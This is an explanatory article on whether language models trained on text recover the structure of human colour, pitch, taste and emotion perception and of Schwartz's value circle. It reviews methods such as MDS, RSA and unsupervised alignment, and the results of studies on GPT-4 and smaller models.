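# Can text-trained models recover the structure of human values as they recover colour and other perceptual spaces?

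## Colour space, the value circle and how two structures are compared

Psychologists define human values as broad goals that people consider important across situations, such as security, achievement, pleasure and the welfare of others. People who care a great deal about obeying rules tend to care about tradition too, and less about novelty. Since 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his colleagues have drawn such relations between values as a circle, the *value circle*, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. It resembles the colour circle, where orange is between red and yellow and opposite blue.

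Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn much of the structure of human colour perception by predicting text. It is less clear whether they recover the structure of human values in a comparable way, partly because psychologists derive the two structures using quite different methods.

The answer matters for *value learning*, in which an AI system infers what people value and acts on that instead of on goals its designers wrote by hand. People reveal their values a little at a time. For example, a woman might turn down a promotion to stay near her ageing parents, and a system acting for her would have to guess from that one fact what else she cares about. If the system has learned which values tend to go together in people, it can sensibly guess that she cares more about benevolence, and perhaps tradition, and less about power. But if it has learned only which words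 appear in the same documents, it may guess wrong in cases nobody thought to check.

This pattern of relations is separate from anyone's *priority profile*, meaning how important each value is to one person, group or model. One painter can prefer red and another green, and both can still agree that orange is close to red. Similarly, a priest and a stockbroker may rank the values in nearly opposite order and still both fit the same circle. *Structural fidelity* is the degree to which relations among items in a model match relations among the same items in human data. For values, these are the relations in the circle, so structural fidelity does not measure how the model ranks the values.

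### From colour judgements to a colour map

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem of comparing what two minds contain back to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out if two people experience the same colour differently. Researchers cannot directly compare two people's sensations of red, but they can ask each person whether orange looks more like red or more like blue and compare the answers.

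In 1954 the psychologist Gösta Ekman had 31 people rate the similarity of all 91 pairs of 14 colours, with wavelengths from 434 nanometres (violet) to 674 (red). According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistics language R, the scale ran from 0 for no similarity to 4 for identical, and dividing each pair's average rating by 4 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. A table of these similarities, with a row and a column for every colour, is called a *similarity matrix*.

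*Multidimensional scaling* (MDS) turns such a matrix into a map. The procedure places the colours at provisional positions and compares the distances between them with the dissimilarities in the matrix. It then shifts the points to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until no small shift helps. The remaining mismatch is called *stress*. Many versions require only that the distances have the same order as the dissimilarities, so that the most dissimilar pair ends up farthest apart, and so on. Only the distances are meaningful, so the finished map can be rotated or flipped without losing information.

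MDS arranges spectral colours in a curved band that nearly closes into a ring. A straight line would not fit, because people judge violet and red to be more alike than either is to green, even though the two lie at opposite ends of the wavelength scale. The ring comes from these judgements, not from the physics of light.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used a much larger dataset in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, with ratings of 93 colours by 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. Participants rated pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). Averaging these ratings gave one dissimilarity matrix per group, each covering 4,278 distinct pairs.

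To compare colours without collecting new ratings each time, engineers usually use CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. It gives every colour three coordinates: L* for lightness, a* for the position between green and red, and b* for the position between blue and yellow. The straight-line distance between two colours, √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²), should correspond to how different they look. CIELAB is based on colour-matching experiments averaged into a "standard observer", and its designers aimed for uniformity, so that a step of a given size looks equally large anywhere in the space. The space is close to uniform for small differences and less so for large ones. CIELAB is a useful baseline for research on language models. If a simple formula already agrees well with human ratings, a model's agreement is impressive only if it is better than the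 formula's.

### How psychologists obtain the value circle

People judge the similarity of colours directly. In values research, respondents describe themselves rather than judging whether, say, security resembles tradition, and researchers work out how the values are related by comparing many of these descriptions.

The current instrument is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It measures 19 values, which *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) distinguished within an earlier list of ten. Each of its 57 items is a one-sentence portrait describing what matters to someone, without using the word "values". *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some examples, including a person who finds it important to have a good time and another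 who wants their country to be secure and stable. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Four of the six options express some similarity and two express none, because people regard most values as worthy and make finer distinctions at the upper end. Each value has three items, and the respondent's score on it is their average. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) reports answers from 53,472 people, collected with 32 language versions of the questionnaire.

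The researchers then subtract each person's average across all the items from that person's scores, which is called *centring*. The centred scores show how much each value matters to someone relative to everything else they rated. Next, the researchers correlate these scores across people, which gives 171 correlations for 19 values. A positive correlation between two values means that people who rate one relatively high tend to rate the other relatively high too. MDS turns these correlations into a flat map.

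Schwartz and Cieciuch ran this on the pooled correlations of all 49 groups, each with equal weight. The 19 values came out in the order that the theory predicts, without a single reversal, although the fit is looser in some of the individual groups. Read around the circle, the order is this:

| Region of the circle | Values, in order |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction of thought (forming one's own ideas); self-direction of action (choosing what one does); stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
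| Border | hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (success by social standards); power-dominance (control over people); power-resources (control over wealth and goods) |
| Border | face (keeping one's public image, avoiding humiliation) |
| Conservation | personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) |
| Border | humility (one's insignificance in the larger scheme) |
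| Self-transcendence | universalism-nature (protecting the environment); universalism-concern (equality and justice for all); universalism-tolerance (accepting people unlike oneself); benevolence-caring (the welfare of those close by); benevolence-dependability (being someone they can rely on) |

The order is circular, so the last row is next to the first. Two axes run across the circle, one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

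Schwartz's theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them, and on the pooled map the values within each of the four groups bunch together slightly. To compute with the circle, one therefore has to estimate the spacing from data or assume it. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, assume even spacing. They put value number k at the angle 2πk/19, about 19 degrees from its neighbours, and define the distance between two values as the shorter arc between them divided by half a turn. Since 19 is odd, no value has an exact opposite, and the largest possible distance is 18/19. The even spacing is a convenience, so a model that doesn't match it may still match Schwartz's theory.

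Centring the ratings makes the map of values rounder, but the circular order is visible either way. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, examined six samples, the largest with 54,673 Europeans. In the raw ratings, between 76 and 100 per cent of the correlations among the ten original values were positive, even between opposing values. Some people give high ratings to everything, which raises all the correlations together. When Borg and Bardi required the points to lie on a perfect circle, centred ratings fitted better than raw ones in every sample (in the largest, stress fell from 0.101 to 0.045). Without this requirement, the raw ratings fitted slightly better in all six.

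Schwartz argues for centring because people act on trade-offs between values, so relative importance is what should be measured. Borg and Bardi doubt that the discarded average is only noise. People with high average ratings also reported more sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22), which suggests that some people are more guided by values of any kind. Centring also forces the correlations between values to be negative on average, because each person's scores then sum to zero. For k values of equal variance, the average correlation is about −1/(k − 1). With 19 values this is −0.06, which is far too weak to create strong oppositions and favours no particular order of values.

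The same questionnaire also gives a group's priority profile, which is its average centred score on each value. Typically, benevolence and self-direction rank near the top, and tradition and power at the bottom. These averages don't affect the map, because it is based on correlations, which don't change when everybody's score on a value rises by the same amount.

### How a circle differs from a set of factors

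Most personality questionnaires are based on a different kind of structure. The Big Five model describes people by five traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which researchers found with *factor analysis*, a method that explains many correlated answers by a few underlying dimensions. The ideal is *simple structure*, in which each item reflects only one factor. A question about tidiness, for example, should measure conscientiousness but not extraversion. Items then cluster along the axes, with empty space between the clusters.

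On a circle, items fill that space. Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, list what a circular arrangement, or *circumplex*, requires. Two dimensions are enough to describe it. Items lie between any pair of axes, ideally at equal intervals, and all lie at the same distance from the centre. No rotation of the axes is better than any other. Schwartz's circle illustrates the last requirement, since it can be described by two pairs of axes and neither pair is more correct. Besides the two axes above, Schwartz and Cieciuch use personal against social focus and growth against self-protection. This second pair lines up with the horizontal and vertical of their map.

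A model could separate the 19 values perfectly into 19 clumps and still have no circle, because the clumps need not stand in any order. Looking at a plot has been the most common test for a circle, but Acton and Revelle point out that it is a poor one. They generated 384 artificial data sets, some circular and some with simple structure, and tried ten numerical criteria on them. Four criteria distinguished the two structures, one detected unequal axes, and five did not work. Even good instruments seldom fit a strict circular model. *Evaluating Circumplex Structure*, a guide on R-universe to software for such tests, analyses 1,166 undergraduates' answers about interpersonal problems. The scales fall in the expected order, but a model with equal spacing fits badly.

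### How differences between people can produce a circle

A simple model shows how the circle could arise. Suppose each person favours one direction φ on the circle and gives the value at angle θ an importance of cos(θ − φ). The value at φ then scores 1, values a quarter-turn away score 0, and the opposite value scores −1. Suppose also that people's preferred directions φ are spread evenly around the circle.

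Take two values, at θi and θj. Averaged over people, each has a mean of zero, so their covariance is the average of cos(θi − φ) · cos(θj − φ). A standard identity turns the product into

½ cos(θi − θj) + ½ cos(θi + θj − 2φ).

The first term is the same for everyone. The second runs through positive and negative values equally as φ goes round the circle, and averages to zero. That leaves a covariance of ½ cos(θi − θj). Setting i = j gives the variance of each value, ½, and dividing one by the other gives

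correlation between values i and j = cos(θi − θj).

Neighbouring values correlate strongly, values a quarter-turn apart do not correlate, and opposite values correlate at −1. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centred variables, and *Correlation Matrices in Cosine Space* builds on this geometrical interpretation. Converting each correlation r into the distance √(2(1 − r)) gives 2 sin(½|θi − θj|), which is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1, so MDS recovers the circle.

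The model can be extended to cover some of the ways real answers depart from it. Random error in the ratings shrinks all the correlations by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If each person adds a personal constant to every rating, with variance v across people, the correlation becomes (½ cos(θi − θj) + v) / (½ + v). At v = ½, even opposite values no longer correlate negatively, much as in Borg and Bardi's raw data. Centring each person's ratings removes v.

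The correlation matrix depends on the positions of the values and not on φ, the direction in which an individual leans. But the correlations form a circle only in a population whose members lean in different directions. A single respondent has only one score on each value, so no correlation can be computed. If people nearly agree, so that every φ is close to zero, cos(θ − φ) is roughly cos θ + φ sin θ, and only the second term differs between people. Any two values on the same side of the shared direction then correlate at nearly +1, and any two on different sides at nearly −1, so the circle collapses into two groups.

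*Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* shows that the circle is not an accident of averaging. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz used unfolding, which places people and values on the same map so that each person lies nearest to the values they rate highest. In all five of their samples, the values formed a circle with the people scattered inside it. Individual profiles therefore have the kind of shape that the cosine model assumes, high around some point and falling off on both sides. Locating the values on the circle still required data from many people whose ratings differed.

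### Measuring the match between two structures

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) is the simplest way to compare a human similarity matrix with a model's matrix for the same items. It correlates the entries of the two matrices across all pairs of items. Researchers often use the Spearman correlation, which depends only on ranks, because a model's similarities and a human's ratings rarely share a scale.

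This example uses only four values so that it can be worked by hand. Stimulation, power-dominance, tradition and universalism-concern sit at 0, 60, 150 and 250 degrees, which are their positions to the nearest ten degrees if all the values on the circle are equally spaced. The "human" correlations come from the cosine formula, and the model similarities are invented.

| Pair | Human correlation | Rank | Model similarity | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
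|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation–power | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 |
| Power–tradition | 0.00 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 1 |
| Tradition–universalism | −0.17 | 3 | 0.60 | 1 | 4 |
| Stimulation–universalism | −0.34 | 4 | 0.40 | 5 | 1 |
| Stimulation–tradition | −0.87 | 5 | 0.35 | 6 | 1 |
| Power–universalism | −0.98 | 6 | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 12. With n = 6 pairs, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 12 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 72/210, or 0.66.

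That score looks respectable despite two faults in the imaginary model. First, all the model's similarities are positive, so it represents values as more or less alike but never as opposed. Adding a constant to every entry of a matrix leaves an RSA score unchanged, so the score cannot distinguish opposed values from unrelated ones. Second, power and universalism, the pair in sharpest conflict, rank fourth of six in similarity when they should rank last.

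The six entries are also not independent, because they are built from only four items. To see how easily a score arises by chance, researchers shuffle the item labels of one matrix and compute RSA again. Four labels allow 24 arrangements, and only the correct one and one other reach 0.66 or more. Two in 24 is about 8 per cent, so even a score of 0.66 on four items is weak evidence. Nineteen values allow a far stricter test because their labels can be arranged in many more ways.

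*Procrustes alignment* compares maps instead of matrices. It centres both maps on the same point, rotates, reflects and scales the second to minimise the squared distances between matching points, and then measures the remaining mismatch. Schwartz and Cieciuch fitted each cultural group's map to the pooled map this way and measured the agreement with Tucker's phi, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. By convention, a phi above 0.90 or 0.95 indicates the same structure and one below 0.85 does not. Phi averaged 0.964 on the horizontal dimension and 0.930 on the vertical, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85. The method also works across questionnaires. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* compared eight value types from an older value survey with the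 same eight from a short Portrait Values Questionnaire and found a congruence of 0.97.

RSA and Procrustes both need to know beforehand which item in one structure corresponds to which in the other. *Unsupervised alignment* withholds that information and tries to recover it from the internal relations alone. Kawakita and colleagues use *Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport*. Let D(i, j) be the dissimilarity of items i and j in the human matrix and D′(k, l) that of items k and l in the model's. The method looks for a table Γ whose entry Γ(i, k) gives the weight with which human item i goes to model item k, each item having the same total weight to distribute. It chooses Γ to minimise the sum, over all i, j, k and l, of

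(D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² · Γ(i, k) · Γ(j, l).

The sum is small when pairs that are close in one structure are matched to pairs that are equally close in the other. Since the search can settle on a poor solution, Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times from different starting points and with different strengths of a smoothing term, and kept the solution with the smallest mismatch. Only after that did they use the labels, to calculate the *matching rate*, the share of items paired with their own counterparts. Guessing would get 1 of 93 colours right on average, or 1.08 per cent.

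Unsupervised alignment is a much harder test than RSA. Kawakita and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between CIELAB distances and the ratings of people with typical colour vision, but unsupervised alignment matched only 4.3 per cent of the colours. Between people with typical vision and people with red-green colour blindness, the correlation was 0.57 and the matching rate 7.5 per cent. They also cite earlier work in which the correlation was as high as 0.95 but only the broad categories lined up, with no matches between individual items.

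The four values show how this happens. With so few items, one can try all 24 ways of pairing human values with model values and keep the one with the highest rank correlation, a crude substitute for the full method. The best-scoring pairing reaches 0.89, compared with 0.66 for the correct one, but it gets every value wrong. It swaps stimulation with universalism and power with tradition, which nearly mirrors the correct arrangement. A ring of almost evenly spaced points looks much the same when flipped or rotated, so a low matching rate for values can reflect the circle's symmetry as well as a fault in the model. Colour space has more irregularities that help identify the correct match, including a third dimension.

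Another technique does not use the matrix of similarities. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts a label, such as whether a sentence expresses concern for security. To look for a circle, they can use one probe to predict the cosine of a value's angle and another to predict the sine.

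A hidden state may contain several thousand numbers and the PVQ-RR has only 57 items, so a probe can find weights that fit nearly any labels, even meaningless ones. A fair test scores the probe on sentences that weren't used to choose the weights, and preferably on values that weren't used either. It also repeats the whole procedure with the labels shuffled. A high score is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the score with shuffled labels. For a circle, the most informative control keeps the ring but scrambles the order of the values on it. Yeste and Rosso built one for their work on classifiers that detect values in sentences, placing the same 19 values around the same circle at random. An advantage that persists under the scrambled order comes from circular form in general, not from Schwartz's ordering of the values.

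## How well models recover colour, pitch, taste and emotion

The large chatbots of 2023 rated the similarity of colours much as people do. The hidden states of smaller models match human colour space only loosely, and the match varies with the layer and with how the prompt describes the colour.

### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models that are very small by today's standards. The human data came from a survey in which 51 Americans named the colours of 330 chips from the Munsell chart, a standard set of colour samples. They used 122 terms, 18 of them common enough to analyse. Each term's position in CIELAB is the average position of the chips people gave that name.

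Abdou and colleagues put every colour term into the same simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt", with 18 different objects, and averaged the hidden states. They then ran RSA with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is usually lower than Spearman's. BERT reached 0.24 in its best layer and ELECTRA 0.23. The highest score, 0.33, came from RoBERTa when given single words without a sentence. When they shuffled the colours, none of the correlations was significant.

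These matches are weak, and simpler methods scored almost as high. FastText, an older technique that gives every word one fixed embedding, scored 0.23. Statistics on which words occur within three words of each colour term scored 0.17. The comparison favours the language models, because it uses only the best of each model's roughly two dozen layers. BERT's average score across its layers was 0.19.

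Linear maps gave much higher scores. Abdou and colleagues trained them to predict a chip's three CIELAB coordinates from a model's representation, and scored each map by the variance it explained minus the variance explained by maps trained on shuffled colours. ELECTRA scored highest, at 78 per cent, but the word statistics scored 70 to 72 per cent, which suggests that the test is easy to pass.

The likely reason is that Abdou and colleagues represented each chip by averaging the embeddings of the terms people had used for it, weighted by how many people used each term. If half the respondents call a chip blue and half call it green, its representation lies midway between the two words, whatever the model has learned about colour. Even 18 random vectors in place of the term embeddings would probably do well. In a space of about a thousand dimensions, some linear map sends each vector to the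 right place in CIELAB, and chips with mixed names then land in between. A stricter test would fit the map on some colour terms and score it on others.

Single colour words are also an easy case. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, took 953,522 colours from a website whose users invent names for them, such as "chewed bubblegum pink" or "mathematically perfect purple". They scored each name for subjectivity and concreteness and repeated the linear-map and RSA tests on BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Alignment with colour space was low overall and fell as the names became more subjective. FastText was again hard to outperform.

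The same models did well at comparing two colour descriptions. After nine worked examples, they ranked 81 possible comparatives to fill the gap in sentences such as "rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper", and often put the right one ("darker") first. Subjective names made little difference. A model could get part of that score by favouring common words like "darker" in every sentence, which weakens the evidence. Still, a model may be able to order two colours without having a map that places both correctly.

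### Similarity ratings in six senses

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, treated models like participants in a psychology experiment. They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, to rate the similarity of two stimuli. They collected ten ratings per pair from each model, averaged them, and correlated the averages with human data. These are the correlations they highlight for each sense:

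| Sense | Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 pure tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | Ekman's 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

For loudness and taste, the human data show how often people mistake one stimulus for another, instead of giving ratings. If people identify stimulus x as stimulus y with probability p(x, y), the similarity of the two stimuli is √(p(x, y) · p(y, x) / (p(x, x) · p(y, y))), so stimuli that people often confuse count as similar.

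A low correlation in the table may reflect noise in the human data rather than a failure of the model. In the pitch and consonant data, which Marjieh and colleagues collected themselves, the ratings from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did about as well as people on both. The models could not have memorised these data, which were new, but they could have memorised Ekman's colour ratings, which were published in 1954.

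The models' similarity ratings reproduced some well-known shapes of human perception. Tones generally seem less alike the further apart they are in pitch, but Western listeners hear two tones an octave apart as especially similar. The models' ratings also jumped at an octave (12 semitones), and multidimensional scaling (MDS) of GPT-3's ratings produced a spiral with one turn per octave. GPT-4's ratings of 23 colours (Ekman's 14 and some in between) produced the colour wheel.

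### Matching colours without labels

Kawakita and colleagues also used the harder test of unsupervised alignment. They had GPT-3.5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 rate pairs of the same 93 colours on the same scale as the human participants, and averaged five ratings per pair. The table compares each matrix of ratings with the one from people with typical colour vision.

| Compared with typical colour vision | Spearman correlation | Colours matched without labels |
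|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 (91.4%) |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4 of 93 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 (11.8%) |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5 of 93 (5.4%) |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |

GPT-4 and CIELAB score similarly on correlation but very differently on matching. This is mainly because correlation pools all 4,278 pairs of colours, and most pairs are easy to get roughly right. Suppose the 93 colours form nine families of ten or eleven shades. Only 435 pairs, about a tenth, would lie within a family. A model that gets the families right but confuses the shades within them would still put most of the other pairs in roughly the right order, so its correlation would stay high. Matching individual colours also requires distinguishing similar shades, such as navy and royal blue, using only their distances to the other colours.

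Even after both matrices are scaled to run from 0 to 1, unsupervised alignment is also sensitive to the sizes of the distances, not just their order. People's ratings level off because the scale stops at 7, whereas CIELAB distances keep growing. This difference barely affects a rank correlation but can disrupt the matching. GPT-4 had an advantage because it answered on the same scale as people.

A little more distortion can also change the best assignment from almost all correct to almost all wrong. GPT-4's colour structure is closer to the human one than CIELAB is, but the difference between 85 matches and 4 therefore exaggerates the gap. The errors are informative as well as the match rate. GPT-3.5 usually matched a colour to a similar one, while CIELAB's wrong matches were not even close.

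GPT-4's colour ratings specifically resemble those of people with typical colour vision. Its ratings correlated at 0.67 with those of colour-blind participants, but only one colour matched, as would be expected from guessing.

### How colour geometry changes from layer to layer

A model may represent colours differently in its intermediate layers than in its final answer. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, examined how four open models with three to eight billion parameters represent colour, pitch, taste and emotion at each layer. For colour, they gave the model the unfinished sentence "The description of color given as", followed by a colour code. They took the hidden state at the last position in every layer, computed the dissimilarities between colours, and compared these with human data using RSA and Procrustes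 alignment.

Colour structure was weak in the first layers, formed a clear ring in the early-middle layers and then faded, although it briefly recovered in later layers of one model, Qwen-3-4B. Pitch formed a smooth arc in the middle layers. Taste structure peaked early and was unstable. Its overall map resembled the human one, but the similarities between individual pairs of flavours matched the human ones poorly. This can happen because a flat map of ten flavours smooths out much of the detail.

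Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested five text-only models and one that also processes images. They used colour names instead of codes, with 8,521 plain descriptions in ten languages (such as "dark green") and 21,364 figurative ones in six (such as "garden's darkest night"). Their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares two similarity matrices much as RSA does and equals 1 for a perfect match. For these descriptions, alignment with CIELAB stayed between 0 and about 0.2. It peaked in the first seven layers and had dropped by about 80 per cent by the last layer.

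The score depends partly on the number of colours. With samples of 122 English descriptions, the peaks rose to between 0.20 and 0.26, but the decline remained. Wording mattered more, with peaks of 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions containing a basic colour term, such as "bright red", and 0.07 to 0.10 for those without one, such as "dull teal".

The two experiments place the peak in alignment at different layers, which may be due to their prompts. In three of the five text-only models that Loyola and colleagues (2026) tested on the smaller samples, alignment was highest in the initial embeddings, before the model had processed anything. A word like "red" already has its associations at that point, whereas a colour code is a string of digits and letters that the model needs several layers to decode. Both teams suggest that alignment declines in late layers because those layers help choose the next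 word, for which colour similarity is of little use, but neither team has traced the mechanism.

A model can encode useful information about colour even when its overall match to perceptual colour space is weak. A linear probe on the sixth layer of Mistral-7B told warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. Loyola and colleagues argue that better-aligned layers perform better on such tasks, and in one case alignment and accuracy correlated at 0.70. But the link is modest, since only 15 of the 120 correlations they computed were significant, with an average size of 0.38.

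### Colour codes and sample ratings in the prompt

Marjieh and colleagues, Kawakita and colleagues, and Singh and Chopra all used hex codes to describe colours. A code such as #AAC901 gives the amounts of red, green and blue light as three two-digit numbers in base 16, each from 0 to 255 in decimal. A model could therefore rate similarity by arithmetic, without having learned anything about how colours look.

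Models can read the numbers in hex colour codes. When Singh and Chopra had three open models describe #AAC901, the answers included "yellow-green" and "67.8% red, 81.2% green, 0.4% blue", close to the true values of 66.7%, 78.8% and 0.4%. Singh and Chopra compared the hidden states with human ratings but not with RGB distances, so part of the ring they found could reflect the codes. Their pitch prompts gave frequencies in hertz, and one would expect an arc from any ordered series of numbers.

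Arithmetic on the codes doesn't explain GPT-4's ratings, however. RGB distances correlated less well with people's ratings than GPT-4's ratings did, and matched only five colours. A colour-naming experiment by Marjieh and colleagues also suggests this. They gave GPT-4 the codes of the 330 Munsell chips and asked it to choose from 15 colour names, in English or in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). In Russian, GPT-4 most often chose *siniy* for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 among Russian speakers. The codes were the same in both languages, so the different categories must come from the language. GPT-4 did not always name colours as people did. In English it called 46 chips turquoise, while people called only 15 turquoise.

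Even so, the codes help a great deal, because they place each colour exactly in a three-dimensional space and the model only has to adjust that space to match human perception. The results for the six senses fit this. Correlations were highest for pitch, loudness and colour, where one or a few numbers can specify the stimulus, and lowest for consonants, tastes and instruments. Alignment was weak with colour names alone, but those experiments also used smaller models and examined hidden states instead of answers, so they don't isolate the effect of the codes. Asking one large model to rate the same colours by code and by name would isolate it.

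Marjieh and colleagues also included three human ratings as examples in every prompt, always for the same three of the 91 colour pairs. Three ratings can show a model how to use the scale but are too few to convey a colour wheel. Kawakita and colleagues gave no examples and still found a correlation of 0.77 and 85 matches.

### Training on images

Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's correlation with human judgements was higher than the average of the two older models by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, so it may have learned about colour from images, but they would not explain the gain for pitch. Better training on text is a simpler explanation for gains of similar size in all four.

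Kawakita and colleagues also showed patches of colour to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and it matched slightly fewer colours than GPT-4 did from the colour codes. So GPT-4 doesn't need to see the colours to compare them, but it may still rely on what it learned from images in training. The text-only GPT-3.5 matched only 11 colours. Text alone can therefore produce the rough layout of colour space, but the close match of individual colours comes from a model that also learned from images. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes Wickramanayaka and Oizumi's comparison of sixteen networks. In that comparison, the closest fine-grained match among networks that process pictures came from CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions.

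Images seem to matter more for a different kind of judgement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of about 4,442 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven questions asked about qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six asked how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a given sense ("How much do you experience 'flower' by smelling?"), and five asked about actions with parts of the body.

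Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. GPT-4 matched the level of agreement between people on all seven general questions, four of the six about the senses and two of the five about movement. GPT-3.5 matched it on four of the general questions and none of the others. GPT-4 improved more on GPT-3.5 the more closely a question was related to vision, which accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini's improvement over the text-only PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. Training on images is not the only difference between the newer and older models, but a general improvement would not obviously favour questions related to vision.

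These findings are compatible with the good results for colour and pitch, because Xu and colleagues asked how much each sense contributes to a concept, while the similarity studies compared stimuli within one sense. A model can place orange between red and yellow and still misjudge how strongly people experience a flower through smell.

Learning from images also does not guarantee human-like sensory ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, which accepts images, the same kind of question. Its ratings of how strongly English words relate to vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's ratings. Across all the senses and movements, the RSA correlation was 0.19. Further training on human ratings raised the RSA correlation to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English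 words. Human ratings thus make the structure easy to teach, but a match that appears only after such training is not evidence that the model had recovered that structure from text. On one test of sensory knowledge in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), the text-only model BERT scored highest, with 72 per cent correct.

### People blind from birth

People who have never seen colours offer an independent test of how much language can convey about colour, and they learn a good deal. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* cites research in which people born blind had consistent colour associations acquired through language. Their beliefs matched those of sighted people more closely for natural things, such as bananas, and for objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than for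 other artefacts.

People can know the colours of things without using colour to group them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Kim and colleagues found that blind people also grouped animals by colour quite differently from sighted people. A language model might likewise answer questions about the colour of a banana correctly without using colour when it represents fruit.

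Similarity judgements outside colour show a comparable gradient. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that the judgements of blind and sighted people correlated in every category of words. The squared correlation was 0.87 for verbs about the mouth, but 0.47 for mammals and 0.37 for birds. Blind people also agreed with one another about birds less than sighted people did (average correlations of 0.19 and 0.44). Evidently, what they had heard about birds was compatible with different ideas of how birds resemble each other.

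Blind people are an imperfect comparison for language models. They have touch, hearing and a body, which models lack, but models have read far more descriptions of colour than anyone could hear in a lifetime.

### Emotion: a circle or a V

Psychologists often describe emotions by *valence* (how pleasant they are) and *arousal* (how activating they are). In 1980 James Russell arranged emotions in a circle around these two axes, so emotion is the domain here whose structure is most like the value circle. Valence and arousal were among the general questions on which GPT-4 did about as well as people.

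Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on Reddit comments that human readers had labelled with emotions. For each model, they kept the comments it labelled correctly and trained a classifier to separate each pair of emotions using the model's hidden states. They treated emotions that were easier to separate as further apart. They then used MDS to turn these distances into maps, and Procrustes alignment to compare the maps with human ratings of valence and arousal for 17 emotion words. The match was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32 when tested against 2,000 random shufflings of the labels.

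The maps show only a small part of the structure, though. Choi and Weber estimated that the distances between emotions in Gemma occupy about 17 dimensions. The maximum for 20 emotions is 19, so the emotions were all nearly equally far apart. Valence and arousal appear as slight departures from this equal spacing.

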